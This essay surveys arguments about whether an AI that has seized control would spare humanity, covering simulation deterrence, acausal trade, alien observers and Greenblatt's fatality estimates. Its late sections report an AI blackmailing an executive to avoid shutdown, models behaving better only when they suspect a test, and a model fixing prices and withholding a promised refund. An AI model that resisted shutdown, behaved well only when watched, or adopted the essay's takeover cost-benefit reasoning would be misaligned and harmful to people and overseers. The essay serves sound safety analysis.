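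An AI would have to be extremely patient to spare people because of a meeting 200 million years away. If it discounted future gains by only one part in a million each year, it would place almost no value on anything that distant. If it didn't discount the future at all, the delay wouldn't matter, and even a small chance of a good alliance might justify keeping people. But such an AI, like the patient landowner, would also be the most willing to convert the Earth.

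Soares doubts that many aliens would punish an AI for this. He compares people who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its side of a bargain to players who cooperate whatever their opponent does, and he sees no particular reason for other players to avenge them. He accepts that some aliens might object on principle, but thinks they would influence the AI only to the extent that they were willing to give it something it wanted. An AI might also worry that aliens would be impressed by ruthlessness and see an AI that had spared a potentially dangerous species as careless or easy to exploit.

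### Successors

Nearly two thousand years ago, in a letter about slavery, Seneca advised his friend Lucilius to treat his inferiors as he would want a superior to treat him. The mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 wrote one of the first papers on superintelligence, later proposed a similar rule for relations between minds of different abilities. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge called Good's rule a wonderful idea, but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

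Van Belle (2026) calls the idea "recurprocity" in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. A superintelligence that treated humans well might hope for similar treatment from its own successor, which might have the same hope about the next one. Van Belle is highly confident in the principle but says no empirical evidence supports it. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs before those of humans.

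The prospect of a stronger successor gives an indifferent AI a reason to spare humans only if doing so would make the successor more likely to spare the AI. Suppose that sparing humans takes 1 unit of resources, that being spared would be worth 1,000 units to the AI, and that the AI sees a 1 percent chance that a stronger successor will appear. Sparing humans is then worthwhile if it makes the successor at least 10 percentage points more likely to spare the AI, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.

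The successor might be merciful because it had the same worry about the AI that would come after it. Pensions work somewhat like this. Today's workers support retired people partly because they expect the next generation to support them. But if everyone knew which generation would be the last, its members would have no reason to pay, since nobody would be left to support them. The generation before could foresee this and stop paying too, and so on back to the present. The arrangement lasts only if each generation thinks another will probably follow, and anyone who refuses to pay can expect to lose their own pension. Similarly, a chain of merciful AIs would require each one to believe that something stronger might still come and would punish an AI that had killed its creators.

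Chakrabarti applies the idea to agents that the AI itself creates. If it sends some to distant stars, it can't supervise them closely, because its messages travel no faster than light. Their goals may gradually change, and they might become dangerous. By sparing humans, the AI could help establish a norm against killing one's creators. He warns that human norms developed among people who have short lives, live close together and resemble one another, so those norms may not apply to AIs.

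An AI that wanted its creations to spare it would do better to design them to care about it than to set an example by sparing humans. Its human developers had failed to solve this design problem, but a superintelligence might solve it. Setting an example would matter mainly if the AI couldn't solve it either, or if somebody else built the successor. Even then, the successor might not treat the AI's handling of humans as a precedent. It could decide that the important difference was between machines and animals, and spare the AI even if the AI had killed humans.

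Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, combines these possibilities into a "great universal deal". Humans, AIs, aliens, the owners of simulations and future versions of the same AI would all agree to preserve the life and values of their creators. An AI that kept the deal could benefit in several ways without being sure which kind of observer existed. But adding observers doesn't strengthen the argument if most don't care about humans, and some may want the AI not to preserve them.

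### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that a "cosmic host" of the most powerful beings may set norms for everyone else. The host could consist of alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the makers of our simulation, if we live in one. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists, partly because a very large or infinite universe would contain many advanced civilisations. Its members might have agreed on rules, much as states agreed on the Geneva Conventions. He expects superintelligences to follow these rules insofar as this is prudent. If the reasons for following them were purely moral, he says, a superintelligence might also need moral motives, which an indifferent AI might lack.

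The host could influence an AI that it could never reach. Suppose a member of the host controls a distant galaxy and predicts that the AI is following the norms on Earth. That member could reward the AI by making some paperclips in the distant galaxy. This would be acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by acting on predictions of each other's choices. An AI that considered only the effects its actions cause would ignore the offer, because nothing it did on Earth could affect the distant galaxy. An AI that thought its choice was linked to the prediction, or to the choices of similar AIs elsewhere, might accept.

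Even if the host exists, its norms may not protect people, and Bostrom doesn't say that they would. He thinks the host would probably care less about what a new AI wants than about whether it is cooperative, which may depend partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. An AI could cooperate fully with the host and still kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom also allows that the host may consist mostly of AIs that escaped their creators' control. If they all shared one goal, he says, they might prefer that humans fail to control their AI too, so that it joined them. A host made up mostly of such AIs would be very unlikely to adopt a rule that condemned most of its members.

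*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. An AI that took the host seriously would have to guess the host's rules with no evidence about its members. It might guess that the host protects creators, but could as easily guess that the host wants empty planets left alone or every star put to use.

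### Inspection, fakery and cheap gestures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs may not need reputations, because they could inspect one another's workings. They could also redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. One reply is that inspection is dangerous between strangers, because an AI that opened itself to a stronger one might reveal weaknesses, while the stronger one might still hide its real aims. A living human population could be safer evidence of an AI's trustworthiness, since anyone could observe it without seeing inside the AI.

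This is a fair point about first encounters, but inspections don't have to reveal everything. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other but still let each other's inspectors count their missiles under a 1987 treaty. AIs might find ways to prove that they would keep a particular promise without revealing much else. An inspection's findings might also be bad for humans. They could show that an AI kept its promises to equals but killed weaker beings when it was profitable, and an equal might be satisfied with that.

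Observers who relied on seeing people alive and well would have to know that what they saw was real. In June 1944 the SS allowed the Red Cross to visit Theresienstadt, a ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia. Before the visit, the SS had planted gardens, painted buildings and deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the place look less crowded. The Red Cross delegate, Maurice Rossel, wrote a favourable report. A superintelligence could deceive visitors much more convincingly. It might alter people's brains so that they seemed content, or kill everyone and create new people when visitors approached. Miller and his co-authors think that aliens might notice if people had been recreated, perhaps by comparing them with old radio signals from Earth, but the AI would have copies of the broadcasts too.

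An AI that had kept people safe would want to prove it, so it might welcome observers and keep records that were hard to forge. Visitors could then be suspicious of any AI that refused to let them look around freely. Inspection would help only if visitors arrived soon enough, since one who came millions of years later would see mainly what the AI had chosen to keep.

If the observers did know what had happened, an AI's concern for its reputation would protect far more people than option value or curiosity would. A few thousand people might be enough for research, but the observers would object to the AI killing the rest. It might still reduce the population slowly by limiting births, which the observers might or might not mind.

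Another common objection is that sparing people would prove little if it took only a tiny share of the AI's resources. Suppose half of all AIs keep their bargains. All of these spare their creators, and so do 90 percent of the rest, because it takes so few resources. An observer who learns that an AI spared its creators should then raise the chance that it is reliable from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. But if the observer learns that the AI killed its creators, they can be certain that it isn't reliable. Employers similarly learn much more about an applicant from a conviction for fraud than from the absence of a criminal record.

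An AI can therefore have reason to spare humans when doing so takes few resources, because killing them would suggest to other agents that it is unreliable. This assumes that reliable AIs spare their creators. If most reliable AIs killed theirs, because nobody they dealt with objected, observers would learn little from seeing another AI do the same. Either pattern could sustain itself once AIs expected it, and people have no way of knowing which one an AI would expect.

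An AI could send a clearer signal by being much more generous to people than it had to be. That would be better for people, but it would take more resources, so the AI would need to expect more in return. The generosity would also mainly show that the AI was rich or liked humans, not that it kept its promises to other AIs.

### Selling brain scans

Soares accepts as plausible that an AI might preserve something of humanity to sell to aliens. Before killing people, it might scan their brains and store the scans in case it later met a buyer. Kind aliens might buy the scans, revive the people and give them somewhere to live. He considers this more likely than a bargain with agents in other universes, because the buyer and the seller could meet.

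He doesn't count it as human survival. Everyone would have died, and the AI would have used up the part of the universe that people might otherwise have settled. Whether anybody lived again would depend on the aliens' kindness and competence, not on any bargain between people and the AI. He thinks a remote chance of revival is no reason to stop calling this death, just as belief in an afterlife is no reason to stop warning people about danger. Someone who cared less about distant galaxies might value the revival more, particularly if they believed that a perfect copy of a person was the same person, but the revival would still depend on the scans being good enough and a buyer coming.

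Scans would have clear advantages for the AI over living people, because they need no food, can't build a rival and can be stored for millions of years. The AI wouldn't need a good reputation to sell them, since a buyer who despised it might still pay to rescue its victims. By the earlier test, scans are a good substitute for living people if the AI wants something to sell, but they would do little to show that it behaves well.

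Aliens who wanted to help might also hesitate to buy scans. A museum that pays for looted statues encourages more looting, and aliens known for buying scans would give other AIs a reason to scan their creators and kill them. The aliens could avoid this by paying much more for living people whom no AI had harmed. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to keep people alive, if the extra payment was worth more to it than using the Earth in the meantime.

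## Caution about being in a simulation

An AI that had found no aliens or rivals still couldn't rule out that its world was a computer simulation, run by someone who might want to see what it would do to people. Several writers have argued that this possibility would lead even an indifferent AI to spare humanity. Some of the beings that might run a simulation would reward an AI for sparing humans, and sparing them would take only a tiny share of its resources. Even a small chance of the reward could therefore be worth more to the AI than the Earth. Since the AI couldn't tell a simulated Earth from the real one, it would spare people on both.

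### From a threat to an offer

Rolf Nelson suggested the idea in 2007. He imagined a rogue AI that wanted to complete some enormous calculation and planned to turn the Earth into computers to do it. People could announce beforehand that if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate many rogue ones. A simulated AI that left people alone would get its calculation done, and the friendly AI would switch off any that attacked them. A rogue AI that couldn't tell whether it was real would do better to leave people alone.

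Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, gave the plan a small but not negligible chance of working and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Developers who were sure their own world was real might program the AI to assume so too. Or the AI might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. A commenter, Michael Vassar, added that the AI might have reason to think it was in a different kind of simulation, with different rules. He also doubted that people could bind themselves to run the simulations after they had succeeded.

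Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds with experiences like ours live in simulations. He left open whether we do, since nearly all civilisations might die out before they could run such simulations, or choose not to. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he applied this argument to AI and called the effect "anthropic capture". An AI that took seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation might restrain itself to please a simulator that didn't exist, so people might benefit from its restraint without building a simulation.

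Turchin takes up Nelson's idea in his message to future AIs, arguing that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence and has an unknown number of levels. Miller and his co-authors make a looser version of the argument in their open letter. They expect future humans to simulate the present era very often, if only as a video game, and they promise to be kind to any simulated AI in their power that has respected humanity. They also suggest that an AI able to kill everyone will have proved Bostrom right about the dangers of AI, and should therefore give his simulation argument more credit. But Bostrom's two arguments have little in common, and an AI could easily accept one and reject the other.

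### Matolcsi's proposal

The source of the reward isn't very clear in any of these versions. The reward can't come from what the AI gives up. Soares gives the example of an AI that lets people have half the universe, hoping they will use it to run simulations and give back 1 percent. That AI ends up with 51 percent of the universe, when it could have had all of it.

In 2024, David Matolcsi answered this with a proposal in which the reward comes from humans in other worlds, where humanity has built an AI that shares its values and settled a large part of the universe. These humans spend a small fraction of their wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the full reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must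 also alter itself so that it will never harm them and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI real planets. Matolcsi suggests the following rates.

| What the AI does | Payment in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 10 |
| Kills some people while taking over | Less than 10, depending on how many |
| Permanently leaves some people alive and free | At least 2 |
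| Kills everyone but runs conscious copies of them | 2 |
| Refuses to cooperate | None, but perhaps a computer to run on |

He would give as many as ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He published the proposal mainly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that civilisations like ours run such simulations.

Successful humans in one world give up planets they could have used, and humans in another world who lost control of their AI get to keep the Earth. The real AI on that Earth never meets the successful humans. It spares people because it might have been one of the simulated AIs, or because it thinks its choice is linked to theirs. This is acausal trade, like the bargain with a distant member of Bostrom's cosmic host, except that the AI has some evidence about what the other side wants.

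### How large the reward has to be

Let *q* be the chance, in the AI's opinion, that it is in a simulation that rewards sparing humans. Let *r* be the reward and *c* the resources needed to spare them, both as shares of what the AI would otherwise control. The AI spares humans if

$$q \times r > c$$

(Strictly, it loses *c* only if its world is real, but this hardly matters when *q* is small.)

Suppose *q* is 1 in 1,000, *r* is a millionth, and *c* is 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, the fraction of the sun's light that reaches the Earth. The expected reward is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−9</sup>, more than twice *c*, so the AI spares people.

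If other simulators would reward the AI for wiping people out, and this reward is worth 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> in expectation, the advantage of sparing people falls to 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. That is less than *c*, so the AI kills everyone, even though it still expects more from the friendly simulators than from the hostile ones.

On the same figures, the argument would do little to prevent violence during a takeover. If the AI killed half of humanity and lost half the reward, its expected loss would be 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. It would accept that loss if the killing raised its chance of winning control of everything by more than one in two billion. Matolcsi concedes that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction for this reason.

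Successful humans might seem able to make *q* as large as they like by running more simulations. But if they have a fixed amount to spend, this leaves less for each simulated AI. Let *p* be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, and *N* the number of simulations that they run in each. For every 1 − *p* real AIs facing the choice, there are *pN* simulated ones, so sparing humans pays if

$$pNr > (1 - p)\,c$$

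*Nr* is the total that humans in each successful world give to simulated AIs. An AI that only wants more resources in expectation will respond to that total the same way whether it goes to one simulated AI or is split among a million. If humans succeed in one world in ten, they have to offer more than nine times *c*, and if they succeed in one in a thousand, more than 999 times *c*. Even 999 times *c* is less than a millionth of their resources, if they control as much as the AI would have.

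Matolcsi accepts this but would still run many simulations, in case the AI was swayed more by the thought that it was probably in a simulation than by a calculation about distant payments.

### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Soares doubts that humans succeed often enough to pay. He thinks the outcome may be nearly fixed already, like the fate of a bridge whose steel was either sound or rotten when the builders bought it. A forecast that gives humanity a 20 percent chance would then reflect only the forecaster's uncertainty, not the share of worlds with our past that turn out well. Soares uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every chance event splits the world. If humanity needed 75 such events to go its way, each with even odds, it would succeed in only one world in about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. He estimates that the survivors could then barely buy back a single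 star, even if they offered everything they had.

Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that the outcome is so fixed. He mentions chance events that could affect it, such as a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halts chip development, or El Salvador legalising experiments with designer babies. He also argues that the payers don't have to share our recent history. They could be any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea, including one that diverged from ours 200 years ago. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related point. Whether a particular researcher was ever born depended on chance, so anyone who thinks that one researcher's work improves humanity's odds by even one in ten billion can't also believe that success was out of reach in all but one of 10<sup>22</sup> worlds. This is a good reply to the extreme figure, but one in ten billion would still make the trade difficult,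 as Greenblatt acknowledged. With the value of *c* used above, the survivors would have to pay about four and a half times what they owned.

Greenblatt thinks other evolved species could help. Before a species knows how well it will handle AI, it has reason to want an insurance scheme in which those that succeed rescue those that fail. If evolved species keep control in 1 percent of cases and spend a millionth of their wealth on rescues, the AI can expect one part in 100 million, about 22 times *c*. Soares replied that nobody sells cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour. Species that looked at humanity carefully would see a bad risk, and people would have to rely on charity. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before the first cigarette. That is true, but a species that has already succeeded gains nothing by paying, so it would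 pay only if it honours agreements it would have made before it knew the outcome.

The same problem affects Matolcsi's own promise. He wants to commit now because he is afraid for his friends and family, and he worries that after a million safe years he might think the planets had better uses. Soares expects something like this, because he thinks one large universe could hold more than twice as much of what people value as two small ones. Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised to spend only a hundred-millionth of the fortune on toys would usually keep the promise as an adult. Another commenter argued that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep their promises, and that an even chance would be enough. In the example above,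 an even chance would be barely enough, because halving *q* lowers the expected reward to 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

Soares also objected that successful humans wouldn't know what to offer, because the AI that killed their counterparts might want paperclips, gold obelisks or countless other things. Matolcsi answered that they could simulate a random sample of the AIs that humans might have built. If one in a hundred wanted obelisks, about one payment in a hundred would go to an AI that wanted obelisks, and the trade would balance overall. Soares feared that the simulators would waste most of their payments on AIs that never arise in reality. He dropped this objection while the two were negotiating a bet about it, partly because simulators could wait for real species in their part of the universe to build an AI, then deal with that AI. In his view, the hope is then much the same as hoping that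 aliens will buy people from the AI.

### Who else might be running the simulation

Even if the AI is in a simulation, whoever runs it may not care about humans. Soares asks why simulators wouldn't reward the AI for pursuing its own goal well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thinks people focus on simulators who like humans because they want things to turn out well.

Matolcsi replies that an AI would have particular reasons to suspect humans of simulating it. It would be living through the most dangerous moment in human history, which the survivors' descendants would be especially likely to simulate. It might also have read essays by people who said they wanted to run such simulations, and nobody has written similar essays about corkscrews.

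Most of the other simulators would give the AI no reason to kill humans. An AI that suspected a reward for corkscrews could spare the Earth and make them somewhere else. Only simulators who wanted people dead, or who rewarded the fastest possible expansion, would push the AI towards killing them. One commenter pointed out that these could include AIs that had already taken over, which could simulate younger AIs and reward them for ignoring humans. But the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. An AI that valued every planet equally would gain about one planet for each young AI it persuaded, while some humans would give up ten planets to save one Earth, so the humans would usually offer the larger reward. The figure of 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for hostile simulators may therefore be too high, though nobody has a good way to estimate it.

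The argument also applies to humans. A commenter suggested that in worlds where crows evolved to build civilisations, their descendants might run simulations and reward anyone in them who treated crows well. Matolcsi granted that this gives people a slight extra reason to be kind to animals, but doubted that anyone would run such simulations, since no crow 50 million years ago was worried that primates would win. He thinks people are probably in a simulation too, but hasn't found anything they should do differently because of it. An AI that was equally unsure what its simulators wanted might reach the same conclusion and carry on with its plans.

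### Whether the AI could tell

Soares thinks a superintelligence would recognise that it was in the real world, which contains far more computing power than people today could put into a simulation. The AI could solve problems that need that much power, or make brilliant trades on the stock market and check whether the market reacted as it would if billions of real people were behind it. Nelson, in the comments on his 2007 list, passes on a reader's similar worry that the AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to see whether its world could keep up.

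These tests would expose simulators with today's technology. They would work much less well against a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, which might also tamper with the AI's senses or reasoning. Matolcsi's rules also disqualify an AI that starts testing, so to earn the reward it must make its permanent commitment while it is still too weak to find out whether it is in a simulation.

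The deadline matters because the AI's suspicion would probably fade. As it spread to other stars, it would find it less plausible that anyone would simulate so much for its benefit. With the figures used earlier, it would stop sparing people once *q* fell below about 1 in 2,200. Caution alone might therefore protect people only for the first few years, whereas a commitment made early would protect them for as long as it held. Turchin's many levels of simulation could slow the decline in *q*, since an AI that escaped one simulation couldn't be sure the next world was real.

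But under this deadline, the AI would also have to make an irreversible decision when it understands least. It might not yet know how to alter its own goals reliably or be able to predict what distant humans would offer in return. Greenblatt noted that sparing people also takes the most resources at this point, because the AI still needs the Earth's factories and people could still threaten it.

The simulators' scruples could also help an AI tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi wants every being in the simulations, including the AI, to end up glad that it existed. An AI that found its own existence unbearable could conclude that no kind simulator had made it and that it was free to do as it liked.

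### Threats and decision theories

If the AI thinks it might be in a simulation, the argument works with ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning, because if it is in one, sparing people would cause the simulators to reward it. An AI that was certain its world was real would accept the offer only if it treated its choice as linked to the choices of AIs like it, as in a bargain with the cosmic host.

Soares warns against assuming that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would be cooperative by nature. It would trade only when it expected to get more paperclips that way.

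Such an AI might also refuse to respond to threats, meaning attempts to influence it by promising to make it worse off than if nobody had tried to influence it, because an agent known to give in to threats will receive more of them. Nelson's friendly AI, which switches off simulated AIs that misbehave, can look like a threat. A critic of his plan suggested that a rogue AI would do best to make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the world, so that anyone who simulated it would see that threats were useless. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by offering the AI only gains, so that even an AI that refuses should end up better off than if the simulators had never created it.

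He thinks people could ask for more from an AI that cared mainly about its own survival. If it handed the world over to a new AI that shared human values, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only left people alone, they would give it an even chance of surviving, and if it did neither, at most a one in four chance. This plan is weak because anyone else could make such an AI the same sort of offer. Nelson had also noticed that some AIs might respond by creating large numbers of simulated copies of themselves. An AI that did so and treated its copies well could reasonably expect to be one of them, and would have less to fear from human simulators.

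### Taboos and sacred groves

People have long restrained themselves for fear of punishment by someone they couldn't see. In Kodagu, a district in southern India, villagers traditionally leave certain groves uncut because a deity lives there and may harm anyone who damages them. *The Role of Informal Protected Areas in Maintaining Biodiversity in the Western Ghats of India* (Shonil Bhagwat and colleagues, 2005) compared 25 of these groves with ten sites in a nearby forest reserve. Threatened trees were more abundant in the groves, trees found only in that region were more abundant in the reserve, and threatened birds were about equally common in both.

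In *The Relations among Threatened Species, Their Protection, and Taboos* (1997), Johan Colding and Carl Folke studied taboos on particular animals and plants. They found 70 taboos that completely forbade using a species, and about 30 percent of these covered a species that conservationists listed as threatened. They stress that rarity was not why people adopted the taboos. The protection was mostly a coincidence, and it left out the great majority of threatened species.

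It also lasts only as long as the belief does. In eastern Madagascar, a taboo long protected the indri, a large endangered lemur. Richard Jenkins and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Patterns of Bushmeat Consumption*, interviewed 1,154 households there and found that the taboo was rapidly breaking down. In Kodagu, official records suggest that the groves shrank from about 6,300 hectares in 1905 to about 2,500 in 1985, as people planted coffee and built houses. Both cases resemble that of an AI whose *q* falls while other uses for the Earth become more attractive.

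Madagascar also has a belief that resembles the fear of hostile simulators. In some villages, people consider the aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur, an omen of death and kill it on sight to avert the misfortune. Fear of unseen powers protects a species only if people think those powers want it alive.

### Careful or careless

Current AI systems often suspect that they are in a test, and this affects their behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, its model Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. The difference could have had other causes, because the experiment did not control which conclusion the model reached.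 But Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the suspicion of a test, and found that the suspicion itself reduced covert misbehaviour.

These results support the idea that an agent will be careful if it suspects it is being observed, but they also show how that restraint could fail. The simulation argument depends on an AI behaving well everywhere because it can't tell tests from reality. An AI that could tell them apart would need to behave well only in tests. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could already distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

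Suspecting a simulation can also make an agent careless. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the participants' own accounts and found that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Something similar may have happened in February 2026, when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business. The model fixed prices with its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Andon Labs thought the model had probably realised that the business wasn't real.

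Milgram's doubters were presumably willing to continue because they thought nobody was getting hurt. An indifferent AI wouldn't care whether anyone was getting hurt, so believing that people were simulated wouldn't in itself make it more dangerous to them. Its behaviour would depend on what it thought the simulators were scoring. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to make money, so a model that recognised the simulation could reasonably infer that money was the score. An AI that had taken over the world would have no such instructions, and it might guess that the simulators wanted to see how many paperclips it could make.

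## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity, and what would be spared

A weak reason to keep people is enough if keeping them takes few enough resources. An AI might think it very unlikely that people will prove useful, or that a simulator is watching, and still leave them alone if they had almost nothing it wanted. The benefit in the earlier test would then be tiny, and *U*, *F* and *D* (upkeep, forgone use and danger) would have to be even smaller. People who expect a superintelligence to spare humanity often say these would be small enough, because the Earth is such a small part of the solar system.

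### The Earth's share of sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly, so at the Earth's distance it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres. Its share is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors but let through the sunlight that reaches Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy.

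In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. He couldn't pay everyone who might ask, because his money would run out after about 2 billion requests.

Commenters replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep something they already had. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the same essay, suggested a comparison in which Arnault seizes a company you founded that made $77 a year and builds it into his fortune. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree, but only because they assume he has ordinary human sympathy. Yudkowsky is writing about an agent without any. He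 is right that having little to lose wouldn't give such an agent a motive to spare humanity, though it would make it easier for some other motive to be strong enough.

### A moving Earth

The figure of 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> assumes that the gap in the collectors can follow the Earth around the Sun. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay mainly about the suffering of small animals, works out what happens if the gap can't. It uses a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

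Over a year, the line from the Sun to the Earth sweeps out a ring. If the mirrors can't move aside, the AI has to leave the whole ring empty. Seen from the Sun, the ring is as wide as the Earth, about 0.005 degrees. If the mirrors are at distance *r*, the ring's share of the sphere is

$$\frac{2\pi r \times 2Rr/d}{4\pi r^2} = \frac{R}{d} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is about one part in 23,000, or nearly 100,000 times the original figure. Arnault would have to give away about $7 million, and the reward in the earlier simulation example would be far too small to persuade the AI. Mirrors that could move aside as the line passed would reduce the loss to about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, but each would need sensors, power and an engine. The AI would also have to keep replacing broken mirrors before they drifted into the gap, and if it stopped, the Earth could slowly go dark.

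These gaps are too small for mirrors so close to the Sun. The calculation treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so a mirror outside the line from the Sun's centre to the Earth can still block light from the Sun's edge. For the Earth to keep all its light, the open ring would have to cover about 0.7 percent of the sphere, and a gap that moved with the Earth would have to cover about one part in 70,000. Ordinary orbits wouldn't keep mirrors out of the ring, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. However, most of the light passing through a wider gap would miss the Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it, so with enough extra equipment the energy permanently lost could still be close to the original figure.

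### Delay

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, and the Earth would lose hardly any sunlight until the last three or four. To spare humanity, a fast-growing AI would have to make other sacrifices before then. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* says the real sacrifice is giving up the chance to turn the Earth into an industrial powerhouse straight away.

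An AI's main reason to hurry is that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and that roughly one in 5 billion of them becomes unreachable each year. On these figures, an AI that delayed for a year would lose about four galaxies, or some 400 billion stars if each galaxy is about the size of ours. It would lose far less by giving people all of the Sun's light for ever.

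How much sparing the Earth would delay an AI depends partly on heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, and according to *Welfare biology and AI*, machines that gave off another 1 percent of that would warm it by about 0.7°C. That 1 percent is more than 90 times the energy that people use today. An AI that doubled its industry every year would reach that level in under seven years, and would then have to build elsewhere or make the Earth uncomfortably warm.

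Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who argued with Soares about simulations, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the comments below it that leaving the Earth habitable would slow the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. He thinks moving everyone into shelters and then using the Earth freely would probably delay it by less than a month. The AI could build at full speed until it was able to make the shelters, then pause if necessary while people moved in. If it paused for the whole move, it would have to move about 270 million people a day to finish within a month, roughly twenty times as many as airlines carry now. But it could move most of them before pausing.

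Greenblatt estimates that sheltering people would take well below a billionth of what the AI would eventually own, and thinks sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth too. This is consistent with Ord's figures, which imply that a three-year delay would lose about 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the reachable galaxies. Almost all of this loss would come early. A few decades later, Greenblatt says, giving people an entire star would take less than 10<sup>−20</sup> of the AI's resources.

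### Danger

The danger people pose could easily matter more than sunlight or delay. If leaving them alive adds one in a million to the chance that the AI loses everything, perhaps because they build a rival, its expected loss is a millionth of everything. That is at least a thousand times Greenblatt's estimate for delay.

The AI could reduce the danger people pose without killing anyone. It could confiscate computer chips and have machines watch people constantly, which would take few resources once it had plenty of machines. But these measures would take away much of people's freedom and make their lives worse.

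The danger is greatest during the takeover, when people can still fight back. Greenblatt doesn't think a slight wish to keep people alive would restrain an AI that could improve its chances of taking over by killing them. One commenter thought an AI only a little smarter than humanity would find an engineered virus the simplest way to prevent resistance. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response than quietly gathering power. He also questioned whether killing 90 percent of people would help an AI much more than killing 30 percent. Other commenters answered that coup leaders spare people partly because they want somebody to govern. That is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with coups, but it doesn't show that killing people would help the AI, which might still depend on human workers.

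### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for these possibilities. He assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, but not if it uploads them, by scanning their brain and simulating it, and they would accept this on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to everyone's death within 300 years.

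| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. He thinks these causes together make extinction about 25 percent likely. If extinction doesn't happen, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die on average. Across both cases, the expected number of deaths is around half of everyone alive. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

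For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that such a motive isn't enough, for three possible reasons. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than one part in a million. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to build shelters would lose much of what it could have had. Or the AI might never get round to keeping people alive, as companies rarely get round to things that matter to them only slightly.

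This leaves about a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He then raises the estimate a little, because the AI might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly. So most of his optimism depends on the 85 percent.

### Where the disagreement lies

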